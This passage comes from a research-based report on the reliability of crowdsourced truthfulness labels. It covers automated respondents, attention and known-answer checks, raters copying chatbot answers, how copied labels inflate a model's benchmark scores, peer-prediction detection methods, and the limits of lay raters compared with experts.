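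Rothschild and colleagues also criticize Westwood for withholding his code, and criticize his follow-up with Samuel Frederick, which reported contamination on a real platform, for omitting its questionnaire, sampling plan and analysis. They suspect the reported contamination rate is too high because Westwood and Frederick don't appear to have applied routine controls first. Gordon is one of the reply's five authors, and Rothschild used to advise Prolific. PNAS rejected the reply in May 2026.

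Each side therefore faults the other for keeping a crucial piece of software private. The evidence so far favours Westwood's critics on how common automated respondents are. In *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Westwood himself told the Association for Psychological Science that the most common form of fraud is probably still people rushing to get paid. But he expects that groups that sell accounts for profit could build better tools than he did.

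Zhang and colleagues asked independent experts to build programs that could complete a survey without being detected. The five tests caught all six programs whose designers hadn't seen the survey. They never caught a seventh, whose designer had full knowledge of the tests but made no attempt to get past reCAPTCHA. That program took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1, so nobody would use it for the money. This protection would disappear for specialist fact-checking that pays $20 a task, or if such programs became much cheaper to run.

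### Attention checks and trap questions

The simplest control is an instructed-response check, an item that tells the rater which answer to pick. It catches people who aren't reading at all but misses many who read only a little. In the survey by Douglas and colleagues, 94 per cent of MTurk respondents chose "strongly agree" when told to, but only 52 per cent could say which of three short videos they had just watched. If everyone who didn't remember the video guessed, with a one-in-three chance of being right, then about 28 per cent of the MTurk sample remembered it, compared with about 75 per cent on Prolific.

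Attention checks do little against automated respondents. *Brief Commentary* (2026), a proposal for detecting AI programs in online research, reports that traditional checks caught 2.3 per cent of 526 such programs. In a Prolific pilot described in Gordon's *Authenticity checks* (2026), four checks caught 32 per cent, and the only program that often failed was one Prolific had built itself. Fourteen per cent of the people also failed, although Prolific had picked them for their high approval ratings. Some checks are bad questions. Douglas and colleagues mention one that asked people whether all their friends were aliens, to which some respondents replied thoughtfully that we are all aliens if there is life elsewhere.

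The visual puzzles tested in *Brief Commentary* are better at detecting software. They caught 97.1 per cent of the programs and wrongly flagged 4.1 per cent of 1,007 people. In Prolific's pilot, which used three puzzles of the same general type, no program passed all three, but 29 per cent of the people also failed at least one. A puzzle that worked in one study should be tested again on real people before a researcher uses it to refuse anyone payment.

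Trap questions are about things that almost nobody has done. Mercer asked about the space station, a made-up social network, service on a rare type of icebreaker, and payments from a government agency that closed in 1920. Eighteen per cent of respondents said yes to at least one. Removing them cut the share of respondents who said yes heavily from 7 per cent to 1, and the share who wrote nonsense or otherwise unusable comments from 12 per cent to 7. The first drop is partly built in, because respondents fail the trap questions by saying yes. The method still suits truthfulness labelling, because a rater who says yes to everything does particular harm to the labels. It doesn't catch people who always say no, or those who click at random and happen to avoid the traps.

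### Known-answer items

Known-answer items are closer to the real task. The researcher mixes a few statements with established answers into the ones that need labels, and drops raters who get too many wrong. If there are five such items and raters must get at least four right, someone guessing true or false at random passes 19 per cent of the time (six of the 32 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers), while a rater who is 90 per cent accurate passes 92 per cent of the time.

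If a fifth of the raters guess, this rule cuts the guessers to about 5 per cent of those who remain and raises the pool's accuracy from 82 to 88 per cent. It also rejects 23 per cent of all raters, and nearly three in ten of the rejected were paying attention. Raising the bar to five out of five makes that much worse:

| Rule | Guessers who pass | Attentive raters who pass | Accuracy afterwards |
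|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| 4 of 5 | 19% | 92% | 88% |
| 5 of 5 | 3% | 59% | 89% |
| 8 of 10 | 5% | 93% | 89% |

Requiring eight correct answers out of ten is better than requiring four out of five on both counts, but it means paying each rater for five more answers. If four of the five items are true statements, someone who always answers "true" will pass. Including at least two true and two false statements among the five prevents this, because anyone who repeats one answer gets at most three right.

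Easy known-answer items only show that a rater is paying attention. Items as hard as the real ones also test ability, but the researcher has to be sure of the answers, because raters who answer correctly will be excluded if the answer key is wrong. The Association for Psychological Science describes networks in which people trade advice on getting into surveys, so researchers should expect a fixed set of answers to leak. Known-answer items also offer little protection against automated respondents, because a chatbot that can produce the correct answers will pass.

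### Timing and consistency

Answering faster than anyone could read is good evidence of carelessness. Douglas and colleagues set their minimum completion time by having an assistant complete the survey as quickly as possible while still reading every question, which took three minutes. A researcher can set a minimum for a fact-checking task the same way, including the time needed to read the source.

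A minimum completion time misses careless respondents who are slow because they are doing something else. The median MTurk respondent took 10.3 minutes, about the same as on Prolific and slightly longer than through CloudResearch, even though MTurk's data was much worse. According to Mercer, earlier research at Pew and elsewhere found that checks for speeding and repeated answers miss most bogus respondents.

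Researchers learn more from how a person uses the page than from how long they stay on it. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the best single test was the typing test, which caught every commercial program told only to pass as human and flagged none of the people tested in person. But a true-or-false label takes one click, which leaves no typing to measure unless the researcher also asks for a written reason. Mouse tracking doesn't require typing, and in Prolific's pilot it caught 94 per cent of programs and passed 96 per cent of people, though Gordon warns that the thresholds probably need to be set again for each survey.

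Researchers can check consistency by asking for the same judgment twice. Douglas and colleagues repeated a question about green energy 21 questions later, and the two answers correlated at 0.54 on MTurk and 0.87 on both CloudResearch and Prolific. Repeating a statement is a weak check for truthfulness labels, because a rater guessing between two options will match their first answer half the time, and a rater who always says "true" will match it every time. Showing a statement and later its opposite catches the rater who always says "true" but still misses half of the guessers. Neither version catches a rater who sincerely holds a false belief, because their answers will be consistent.

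### Qualification tests and approved-worker lists

Researchers can also test people before admitting them. *Online panels in social science research* (2019) evaluated a short screening test on Prime Panels, a CloudResearch service that recruits outside MTurk. People who failed it also did badly on later attention checks and gave unreliable answers to personality questions. Those who passed gave answers about as reliable as published norms.

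Mercer tested a commercial version, CloudResearch's Sentry, which combines short questions with checks on the respondent's device and location. It flagged 48 per cent of respondents, mostly for poor written answers. Removing them cut heavy yes-saying to 2 per cent and unusable comments to 5 per cent. The four trap questions achieved roughly the same result by removing only 18 per cent of respondents. Pew Research Center bought its sample through CloudResearch, so the same company supplied the respondents and made the screen.

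A test of general care may not pick out people who can judge facts. *Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang et al., 2023) describes a qualification process for evaluating summaries, the same kind of work as the faithfulness checks described earlier. MTurk workers first took a qualification test and then a longer task that tested whether they could keep up the standard. Those who passed both agreed well with one another and with workers recruited through CloudResearch, but their agreement with experts was lower than the researchers had hoped. The process would have looked successful if it had been judged only by agreement among workers. The researchers concluded that the workers still needed training in correctness.

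Approval ratings were meant to spare researchers from screening respondents themselves, but they stopped working on MTurk. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* (2026) explains that academics are usually expected to pay everyone who finishes a study, so they rarely reject careless workers and bots. MTurk's standard policy also counted work as approved if the buyer ignored it for 30 days. In the survey by Douglas and colleagues, every MTurk respondent had a rating of at least 95 per cent, yet three-quarters of them fell short of the full standard.

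Approved-worker lists select workers by testing them directly instead of relying on their approval ratings. Hauser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality on MTurk*, compared workers on CloudResearch's approved list, workers it had blocked, and an ordinary sample chosen by approval rating. The approved workers understood more of what they read, passed more attention checks and answered more consistently. The blocked workers did no better than chance on several measures, and the ordinary sample generally fell in between. Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, co-wrote the paper, but the independent study by Douglas and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Neither study tested whether approved workers are better at telling true claims from false ones.

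### Identity checks

In the Pew study, checking respondents' identities made the data worse. Mercer asked respondents for their name and address and looked for them in a commercial database of US voters. Mercer could match only 36 per cent of the sample, and keeping only those respondents raised the share of heavy yes-sayers from 7 to 12 per cent. People who refused to give their details were more careful on average than those who agreed, and some bogus respondents gave details that matched, possibly someone else's.

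Platforms can check more thoroughly because they do it once, at enrolment. Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* describes bank-grade identity documents and more than 110 checks before a participant reaches any study. Prolific refunds double the cost of a response, but only if its own detector flags the response as automated, so a researcher who finds an automated respondent that the detector missed gets no refund. The company also keeps some of its checks and thresholds secret so that cheats can't learn them.

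An identity check at enrolment does not show who uses the account later. Litman and his colleagues investigated MTurk accounts that had produced bad data and found Facebook posts offering worker accounts for sale. When they showed these respondents pictures of objects with different names in American and Indian English (such as eggplant and brinjal), 96 per cent gave the Indian name. Video interviews confirmed that the suspected bots were people, many of whom knew little English. This matters more for fact-checking than for many surveys, because someone who can't read the source can only guess whether it supports a claim.

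### Pay and time pressure

The evidence on pay is mixed. Douglas and colleagues cite an early study in which MTurk workers paid as little as one cent answered personality questions about as reliably as people tested in person, and a later one in which higher pay improved the data from workers in the US and India. In their own survey, three groups received identical pay, but the usable share ranged from 26 to 68 per cent, so pay can't account for most of the difference between platforms. Pay can still affect data quality within a platform. Justin Sulik, a psychologist who has studied bad data on MTurk, told the Association for Psychological Science that one notorious set of responses came from a survey that was long, boring and poorly paid. He suggested that researchers take their own survey before blaming the people who answer it.

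Higher pay also attracts people who want the money without doing the work, so it makes sense to tighten screening when raising pay. Researchers can pay a bonus for correct answers on known-answer items, but this also rewards people who look up or share the answers.

Contractors face a different problem, since many of them can't choose their own pace. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 US data workers, whose median pay was $15 an hour. More than half of those given an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Also, 87 per cent said they were regularly given tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. A union and an advocacy group ran the survey, and it measured workers' opinions rather than their errors. But if the estimates are too short, a careful rater has to either skim the evidence or run over the allotted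 time, and replacing that rater with another careful one wouldn't help.

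## Raters who take their answers from a language model

A rater who doesn't have time to check a claim can ask a chatbot for some or all of the answer instead. The chatbot's answers are often good, sometimes better than the rater's own, so they will pass most checks for carelessness. This is a particular problem for tests of truthfulness, where researchers pay for human judgments so that they can score language models against something other than a language model.

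### Estimates from 1 to 84 per cent

For *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid MTurk workers a dollar each in June 2023 to summarise abstracts of medical papers, a task that is slow for a person and easy for a chatbot. They trained a classifier to detect chatbot text, using summaries that people had written for an earlier study and others that they generated with ChatGPT. It marked 21 of the 46 new summaries as synthetic, or 15 at a stricter threshold, so the paper reports a range of 33 to 46 per cent. With so few summaries, the margins of error extend from 20 to 61 per cent.

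A few weeks later, the same three researchers and three others gave a similar task to 161 people on Prolific. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) estimated the rate of AI assistance at 33 to 35 per cent. In a second experiment with 720 people, the estimate was 27.6 per cent among those who faced no restrictions.

Studies of more ordinary tasks on Prolific have found much less use of language models. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, recorded the keystrokes of 928 participants in three studies between May and July 2025. About 9 per cent submitted text they could not have typed, even though the studies had measures to deter this.

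Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and MTurk in July and August 2025. They suspected AI use when a participant copied a question and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted as many times as there were written questions, or admitted using AI. Four of 50 participants on Prolific and 41 of 49 on MTurk met at least one criterion.

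Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, recruited 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly and were willing to donate both their chat histories and their Prolific records. The records covered 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. Where a ChatGPT message fell within the time someone spent on a study, they used a language model to assess whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer. This method identified such help in 7,100 submissions, or 1.00 per cent.

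| Study | Platform | Task | Evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, 2023 | MTurk | Summarising | Text classifier | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025 | Prolific | Summarising | Text classifier | 28–35% |
| Asher and colleagues | Prolific | Behavioural studies | Keystrokes | about 9% |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific | Privacy survey | Pasting and admissions | 8% |
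| Xu and Malkin | MTurk | Privacy survey | Pasting and admissions | 84% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific | All studies taken | Chat histories | 1% |

### Why the estimates differ

The type of task probably explains most of the difference on Prolific. In both summarising studies, the task was chosen because chatbots are good at it. The chat histories, by contrast, cover everything the 408 people did on the platform, including many studies where a chatbot would have saved them no effort. A fall in use over time is a less likely explanation, because Sehgal and colleagues found no trend over more than three years.

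The studies also measure different things. Keystroke records can show that a person didn't type an answer, but the text may have come from any chatbot, a website or another person. The chat histories cover only ChatGPT, and 76.5 per cent of the donors said they used at least one other AI service more than once a month. Counting those other services could easily double the 1 per cent figure, but to raise it to 9 per cent, people would have to use them for this purpose about eight times as often as ChatGPT.

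The model that read the chats probably missed little. Its judgments were reasonably consistent with those of one of the researchers, who checked 100 submissions by hand (a kappa of 0.76). More importantly, only 1.76 per cent of submissions overlapped with any ChatGPT message, so the rate would be under 2 per cent even if every one of those messages had been about the study.

The choice of participants could matter more. Weekly ChatGPT users probably rely on it more than other raters do, which would make the estimate too high for Prolific as a whole. But the estimate could also be too low. Only 767 of the 2,884 people who qualified for the original study completed it and donated their chats, and someone who routinely passes work to a chatbot has a good reason not to donate. Sehgal and colleagues did find that people who later shared their Prolific records used ChatGPT about as much as those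 who declined, but both groups had already donated their chats, so the comparison leaves out people who refused at the first stage. The estimate also covers only one platform, and research studies rather than fact-checking jobs.

The 84 per cent figure for MTurk has more to do with the state of that marketplace in its last years. About 41 per cent of those respondents came from closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. Across both platforms, 67 per cent of the people suspected of using AI answered a simple comprehension question correctly, compared with 91 per cent of the others. All three chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried got it right, so many of the suspected users were probably pasting chatbot text into the written questions and clicking through the rest at random.

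When old labels are reused, the date they were collected is often the only remaining evidence of whether raters used a language model. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) examined seven survey studies and found significantly more AI-generated answers in those conducted after 2022. MTurk labels collected before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 cannot have come from ChatGPT, though they may still be careless.

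### Choices, ratings and pay

Most research on AI assistance concerns written answers, but raters usually give a truthfulness label by clicking an option. In the chat histories, 52.6 per cent of the assisted submissions involved answers from a fixed set of options, such as choices, ratings, numbers or names. A similar share, 52.2 per cent, involved factual recall, reading comprehension or reasoning, which fact-checking also requires. Prolific offers researchers an optional detector for AI assistance, but it checks only open-ended answers, not labels such as "false", which have no writing style to analyse.

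People also tended to use ChatGPT for only part of a study. Forty per cent of the assisted submissions contained a single exchange. In the rest, the time between the first and last messages was typically about 29 per cent of the time spent on the study. Raters who followed this pattern with a batch of claims would judge most of them unaided and ask a chatbot about a few, perhaps the hard ones, on which a researcher most needs an independent opinion.

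Researchers approved 99.6 per cent of the AI-assisted submissions, compared with 99.7 per cent of the others. In 60 cases the chat showed that the study prohibited AI, and researchers paid for all 60. They may have noticed the assistance and paid anyway, since academics rarely refuse payment, and Xu and Malkin paid everyone regardless of what they suspected. Either way, filtering raters by approval rating won't reduce AI assistance. Better-paid studies also had somewhat more assistance.

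### Contractors who rate and train models

The evidence on the contractors who do much of this work for AI companies is anecdotal. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, interviewed three people working on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand contractors. Two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one of the three admitted using it and shared an apparent termination letter. Another contractor described such dismissals as constant. Mercor, a firm that had hired two of the three, said it prohibits using AI for this work and removes anyone it catches.

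According to an internal document in the same report, reviewers should judge the overall pattern of a person's work and not use AI detection software, because it is unreliable. The signs they look for include repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and very fast completion. The first two appear only in written comments, so a contractor who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better, waits a minute and clicks would show none of these three signs.

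These accounts show that some contractors use AI and that employers catch some of them, but they don't include a rate. The rate can't be estimated from the Prolific figures, because contractors often do long, repetitive jobs under time limits they did not choose. Contractors also have more to lose than Prolific workers, though, since being caught can end the job.

### What copied labels do to a score

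Suppose two models judge whether claims are true. Each is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The raters who supply the reference labels are wrong 15 per cent of the time. If the raters judge the claims themselves, each model scores 78 per cent, as the 90 per cent accurate error detector did in the earlier example.

Now suppose that 30 per cent of the labels are copied from the first model. On those claims the first model always matches the reference, including the ones it gets wrong. The second model matches only when the two models agree, which happens on 82 per cent of claims (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Their scores are

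first model: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.78 = 0.846

second model: 0.30 × 0.82 + 0.70 × 0.78 = 0.792

The first model scores 5.4 points higher than the second, although the two are equally accurate. Another model that was right 95 per cent of the time would still score only 82.9 per cent, which is lower than the first model's score.

| Labels copied | Copied model's score | Equally accurate rival's score | Accuracy a rival needs to tie |
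|---|---|---|---|
| none | 78.0% | 78.0% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 78.2% | 78.0% | 90.3% |
| 9% | 80.0% | 78.4% | 92.3% |
| 30% | 84.6% | 79.2% | 97.4% |

If copying were as rare as the chat histories suggest, the effect would be too small to matter in most comparisons. At 9 per cent, it could decide a close one. For two equally accurate models with independent errors, the unearned lead is

2*ca*(1 − *a*)

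where *c* is the share of labels copied and *a* is the models' accuracy. The lead gets smaller as models improve, but so does the number of errors left to compare. With 30 per cent of labels copied and two models that are 98 per cent accurate, the lead is 1.2 points, when each model has a true error rate of only 2.

The usual quality measures don't reveal the problem, because copying improves them. The copied labels are wrong 10 per cent of the time and the honest ones 15 per cent, so if each rater copies 30 per cent of the time, the overall error rate falls from 15 to 13.5 per cent. Raters who copy from the same model also agree with each other more often. If half the claims are true, kappa between two raters rises from 0.49 to 0.57. A rater who copies every answer has a 92 per cent chance of getting at least four out of five known-answer items right, compared with 84 per cent for an honest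 rater.

Adding raters doesn't help either. A majority vote of three such raters cuts the label error to 6.4 per cent, but the copied model's lead grows slightly, to 5.9 points. Raters who copy the same model share its errors. This meets Dorner and Hardt's condition for reversing a ranking, because the labels are least accurate where the copied model is wrong and its rival is right.

The calculation assumes that raters copy from a model under test. If they copy from a different model, the advantage goes to the tested model that makes the most similar mistakes, which will often be one from the same company. If the two models under test share many mistakes, the gap between them shrinks, but both score higher than they should.

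### Asking, blocking and recording

The simplest countermeasure is to ask people not to use AI. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues combined requests with obstacles in nine versions of the task in the experiment with 720 Prolific workers. Use fell from 27.6 to 15.9 per cent when they asked workers directly not to use a language model and showed the abstract as an image, which prevented copying. A vaguer request to summarise "in your own words" made almost no difference. The image would be less of an obstacle now that chatbots can read pictures.

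Xu and Malkin explained to 50 people on Prolific why they needed real opinions and asked them to agree to work without AI. None were suspected of using it, compared with four of the 50 people who took the ordinary version of the survey. With samples this small, the difference could be due to chance, but the request is easy to add, and it also led one AI browser agent to refuse the survey in all 30 attempts.

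Disabling paste worked badly on MTurk, the only place Xu and Malkin tried it. At least 27.5 per cent of the 51 respondents may still have used a chatbot, and 29 per cent gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation. About 14 per cent sent no keystroke data, which suggests they had altered or switched off the script that blocked pasting. Xu and Malkin recommend allowing paste and recording when people use it. Veselovsky and the larger team also warn that blocking paste removes one of the best signs of AI assistance.

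Asking people afterwards whether they used AI identifies only some of those who did. In the larger summarising experiment, 31 people left strong behavioural evidence of using a chatbot, and 11 admitted it. Nobody in Xu and Malkin's three Prolific groups admitted using AI, not even the five people suspected of it.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, about collecting written answers from crowds. Forty-four per cent had seen AI use in their data. To detect it, they relied most on writing style and unusually fast completion, but speed is a poor guide. People who admitted using a chatbot in the summarising experiment took 22 per cent less time than the others, while the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took longer, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six, though that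 difference could be chance.

Keystroke records are stronger evidence. Asher and colleagues flagged participants who pasted text or pressed far too few keys for the length of their answer, then compared the recorded keys with the final text by hand. The confirmed cases scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than other participants, so a researcher who selected only the best answers would have kept them. They were also more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant, and their questionnaire answers were less consistent.

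None of this is easy to apply to a true-or-false label. Asking for a typed reason would catch a rater who pastes in the chatbot's explanation, but not one who copies its verdict and writes their own reason. Recording when raters leave the page would also flag careful raters, who will leave constantly if the task requires them to look up evidence. In Xu and Malkin's survey, frequent switching did go with suspected AI use, but with many false alarms.

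### Vetting workers across studies

AI use varied widely among the people who donated their chat histories. Sixty-eight per cent had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but 5 per cent of them, 21 people, accounted for 64 per cent of the assisted submissions. Without those 21, the share of submissions that were assisted falls from 1.00 to 0.40 per cent. Sehgal and colleagues therefore recommend that platforms combine warning signs from many studies and vet workers on their whole record.

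A single study is unlikely to identify these people. The published rates imply that even the 21 heaviest users had help on only about 5 or 6 per cent of their submissions, so most of what any one researcher received from them was their own work. A platform that receives thousands of submissions from the same account has a much better chance. The drop to 0.40 per cent is a best case, though, because the heaviest users were picked out with hindsight. A platform would have to identify them from past behaviour, and some would change their habits while others became heavy users.

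In a long labelling job, each rater may judge hundreds of claims, which is enough to compare the rater's judgments with a chatbot's answers. However, dropping the raters who agree most with the chatbot would be a mistake, because a rater and a chatbot that are both usually right will agree on most claims without any copying.

### Scoring raters against a model's labels

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a way to evaluate raters' answers when some raters may have copied from a language model. They build on peer prediction, a family of methods that score a person's answers against other people's without needing to know which are correct. Ordinary peer prediction fails when several raters copy from the same model, because their answers match closely. The new method tests whether two raters still agree after accounting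 for the model's answers.

For yes-or-no labels it works like this:

1. The researcher has a language model label the claims and sorts them into two groups, those the model called true and those it called false.
2. Within a group, the researcher finds how often a rater gives the same answer as another rater on the same claim.
3. The researcher then finds how often the first rater's answer on one claim matches the other's answer on a different claim in the group, and subtracts this from the first figure.
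4. The rater's score is the average of the results for the two groups, weighted by the number of claims in each.

The subtraction removes agreement unrelated to the particular claim. It is the numerator of kappa, P_o − P_e, calculated separately within each group. The full method picks other raters and claims at random and can handle more than two possible answers. It counts two answers as agreeing if they occur together on the same item more often than expected by chance.

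Here are five claims that the model called true:

| | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 | Claim 4 | Claim 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A** | true | true | true | false | true |
| **Rater B** | true | true | true | false | false |
| **Copier** | true | true | true | true | true |

Raters A and B give the same answer on four of the five claims, a rate of 0.8. There are 20 ways to pair one of A's answers with B's answer on a different claim, and ten of those pairs match, a rate of 0.5. Rater A's score for the group is the difference, 0.3. It comes from claim 4, which both raters rejected and the model accepted.

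The copier agrees with B on three of the five claims and on 12 of the 20 mismatched pairs. Both rates are 0.6, so the score is zero. Two copiers would also score zero, because they would agree with each other on every mismatched pair as well as on every claim.

In practice a copier's score won't be exactly zero, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question, and the rater may be using a different chatbot from the researcher's. The method's guarantee is strongest if the researcher's model labels account for everything that a copier's answers have in common with the truth and with other copiers' answers. Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested this condition with five language models and found that it doesn't hold, even when the copied labels and the researcher's came from the same model.

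A weaker condition is enough for simple cheating, in which a rater copies or guesses on some items, regardless of what they are, and answers the rest honestly. Within the groups, two honest raters must have more in common than two copiers, or than a copier and an honest rater. This generally held when the researcher used the same model as the copiers, but not reliably otherwise. If the researcher doesn't know which model the raters use, the proposed remedy is to calculate the score with each likely model and keep the lowest. The weaker guarantee doesn't cover a rater who consults a chatbot only when unsure, and the brief exchanges in the donated chat histories suggest this may be common.

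To test detection, the researchers replaced some of the raters in real datasets with simulated cheats. Up to a fifth of all raters copied from GPT-4, up to a fifth guessed, and up to a fifth mostly gave the most common label. Three of the four tests used MTurk workers' labels for 3,459 social media comments, and the other used 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers by raters recruited on Prolific. The results below give the chance that a randomly chosen real rater outscores a randomly chosen cheat, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

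| Labels | Plain agreement | Ordinary peer prediction | With the model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferred answers | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The new score improved on ordinary peer prediction slightly for the comments and substantially for the preferences. It was also steadier on the preferences. In the worst tenth of trials, ordinary peer prediction fell to 0.43 or below, which means it ranked the cheats above the real raters, compared with 0.77 or below for the new score. When few raters copied, or when each used a different model, older statistical methods did as well or better. The new score usually beat ordinary peer prediction even when the model labelled only half of the items, which keeps the cost down.

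A result of 0.85 is good enough for deciding whose work to examine first, but not for refusing anyone payment, because some real raters scored lower than the average cheat. The test also treated every original label as honest, though some of the MTurk workers may already have been cheating. All four tasks were about opinions, which is the use the researchers intended.

Factual claims are harder for this method, because the score only rewards raters for information that the model's labels don't provide. In the earlier case, half the claims are true, raters are 85 per cent accurate and the model is 90 per cent accurate. Two honest raters would score 0.245 under ordinary peer prediction and 0.088 once the score accounts for the model's labels. If the model is 99 per cent accurate, the second score falls to about 0.01, and telling an honest rater from a copier would take a very large number of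 claims.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, which is that the method may reward the wrong kind of agreement once models are much better than people. If two raters believe the same myth and the model rejects it, both raters' scores go up because they agree with each other and disagree with the model.

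## What raters know and believe

A careful rater who doesn't use a chatbot can still label a false claim as true. Judging some claims takes knowledge that most people don't have, and other claims repeat common misconceptions. Attention checks can't catch these errors, because the rater is paying attention. Different raters also tend to make the same errors, because they probably share the same knowledge gaps and misconceptions.

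### Early comparisons of crowds and experts

Between 2020 and 2023, several teams compared crowd workers with experts. The workers usually did badly, but lack of knowledge explains only part of the difference.

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński et al., 2020) collected ratings of summaries that 16 models had written for 100 news articles. Five MTurk workers and three experts who had written academic work on summarisation scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including factual consistency with the article. The correlation between the two groups' average scores was close to zero. The workers agreed with one another to some extent (their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49, compared with 0.41 for the experts' first round), so they were responding to something in the summaries other than what the experts were scoring. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71 after a second round, in which they reviewed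 their largest disagreements and could see each other's scores.

Three summaries of a story about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover give an idea of what went wrong:

| Summary | Experts' score for consistency | Workers' score for consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and well written | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Contains factual errors | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Accurate, but repeats words and phrases | 5.0 | 3.2 |

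The workers gave their lowest consistency score to an accurate but clumsily repetitive summary. Consistency meant faithfulness to the article, which was on the same screen, so ignorance of the subject is an unlikely cause. Fabbri and colleagues suspect that workers formed one overall impression of each summary, which influenced all four scores. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a similar finding that MTurk workers tend to judge a text more by its form than its content.

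*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) compared MTurk workers with three English teachers. Both groups rated 200 short stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, an early language model that often wandered off the subject. The teachers gave the human stories an average of 3.82 out of 5 for relevance to the prompt, and the GPT-2 stories 2.54. The workers' averages were between 3.46 and 3.71 for the human stories, depending on the day, and 3.44 for the GPT-2 stories.

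Many of the workers were rushing. On average, about 42 per cent of the ratings came from people who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story. Workers were much better at telling human stories from GPT-2 stories when they saw one of each side by side, scoring them 3.49 and 2.70 for relevance. Ratings of 200 stories cost $187.50 from teachers and $144 from workers, so the saving was small. The study measured the quality of fiction, though, so its results are not direct evidence about judging truth.

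*LongEval* (2023) comes closer to truthfulness labelling, because it asked people to detect errors that researchers had planted in summaries. MTurk workers with good approval ratings and Amazon's "Master's" qualification were right 62 per cent of the time, when guessing would give about 50. Freelancers hired through Upwork, who had professional writing experience, were right 90 per cent of the time. Nothing suggests that they were specialists in the summaries' subjects, so careful readers seem to have been enough for this task.

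Knowledge mattered more in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023). Xu, Song and colleagues hired people with degrees in seven fields, from biology to law, to choose the better of two long answers and explain why. They compared 50 of these explanations with 50 by crowd annotators who had rated answers for WebGPT, an earlier question-answering system. The experts mentioned factuality in 36 explanations and the crowd annotators in 20. The crowd annotators more often based their choice on brevity or specific detail, which are easier for a non-expert to see.

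The crowd annotators and the experts had judged different questions, and the experts' explanations were about three times as long, so they had room to mention more. But the crowd annotators also checked facts more narrowly. They generally looked for support in the documents supplied with an answer, which covered only some of its statements. One expert, a biologist, rejected an answer for implying that blood thinners break up clots. A careful rater without that expertise could easily have accepted it.

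### Questions that careful non-experts cannot answer

Results on GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, help separate the effect of knowledge from that of effort. Specialists wrote the questions to be hard to answer by searching the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) recounts that highly skilled people from outside each field averaged over 30 minutes per question, with unrestricted web access, and got 34 per cent right. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25 per cent. If these people guessed whenever they didn't know, they worked out only about 12 per cent of the answers. People who held or were studying for a doctorate in the field got 65 per cent right, or 74 per cent after discounting mistakes they spotted afterwards.

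The specialists wrote the questions to defeat people with search engines, so the 34 per cent score greatly understates how well people do at ordinary fact-checking. It still shows that on some questions, time and web access can't replace training. The benchmark is already out of date as a measure of AI. GPT-4 scored 39 per cent on its hardest 198 questions when it came out, and later models have done much better. A lay rater grading a current model on such questions could answer fewer of them correctly than the model.

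Lay people also have trouble judging answers about medicine and law. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants rated low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) found that people were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on a lawyer's when they didn't know the source. The study didn't measure whether the advice was right, but the researchers think participants may have mistaken the model's more complex language for quality. A rater without legal training might do the same. In science, five of the ten experts who evaluated answers for *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) brought up the problem of plausible but wrong statements that would mislead non-experts.

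Asking a crowd platform for experts may not solve this. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people could tell if "they" in a text meant one person or several. Native English speakers on Prolific who said they had expertise in the English language did no better than those who claimed none (68.5 against 69.0 per cent correct). Local students of the subject, who spoke English as a second language, scored 80.8 per cent. The researchers suspect that Prolific's description of the expertise didn't make clear that it meant linguistics. Inattention could also explain some of the gap with the students.

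### How often physicians agree

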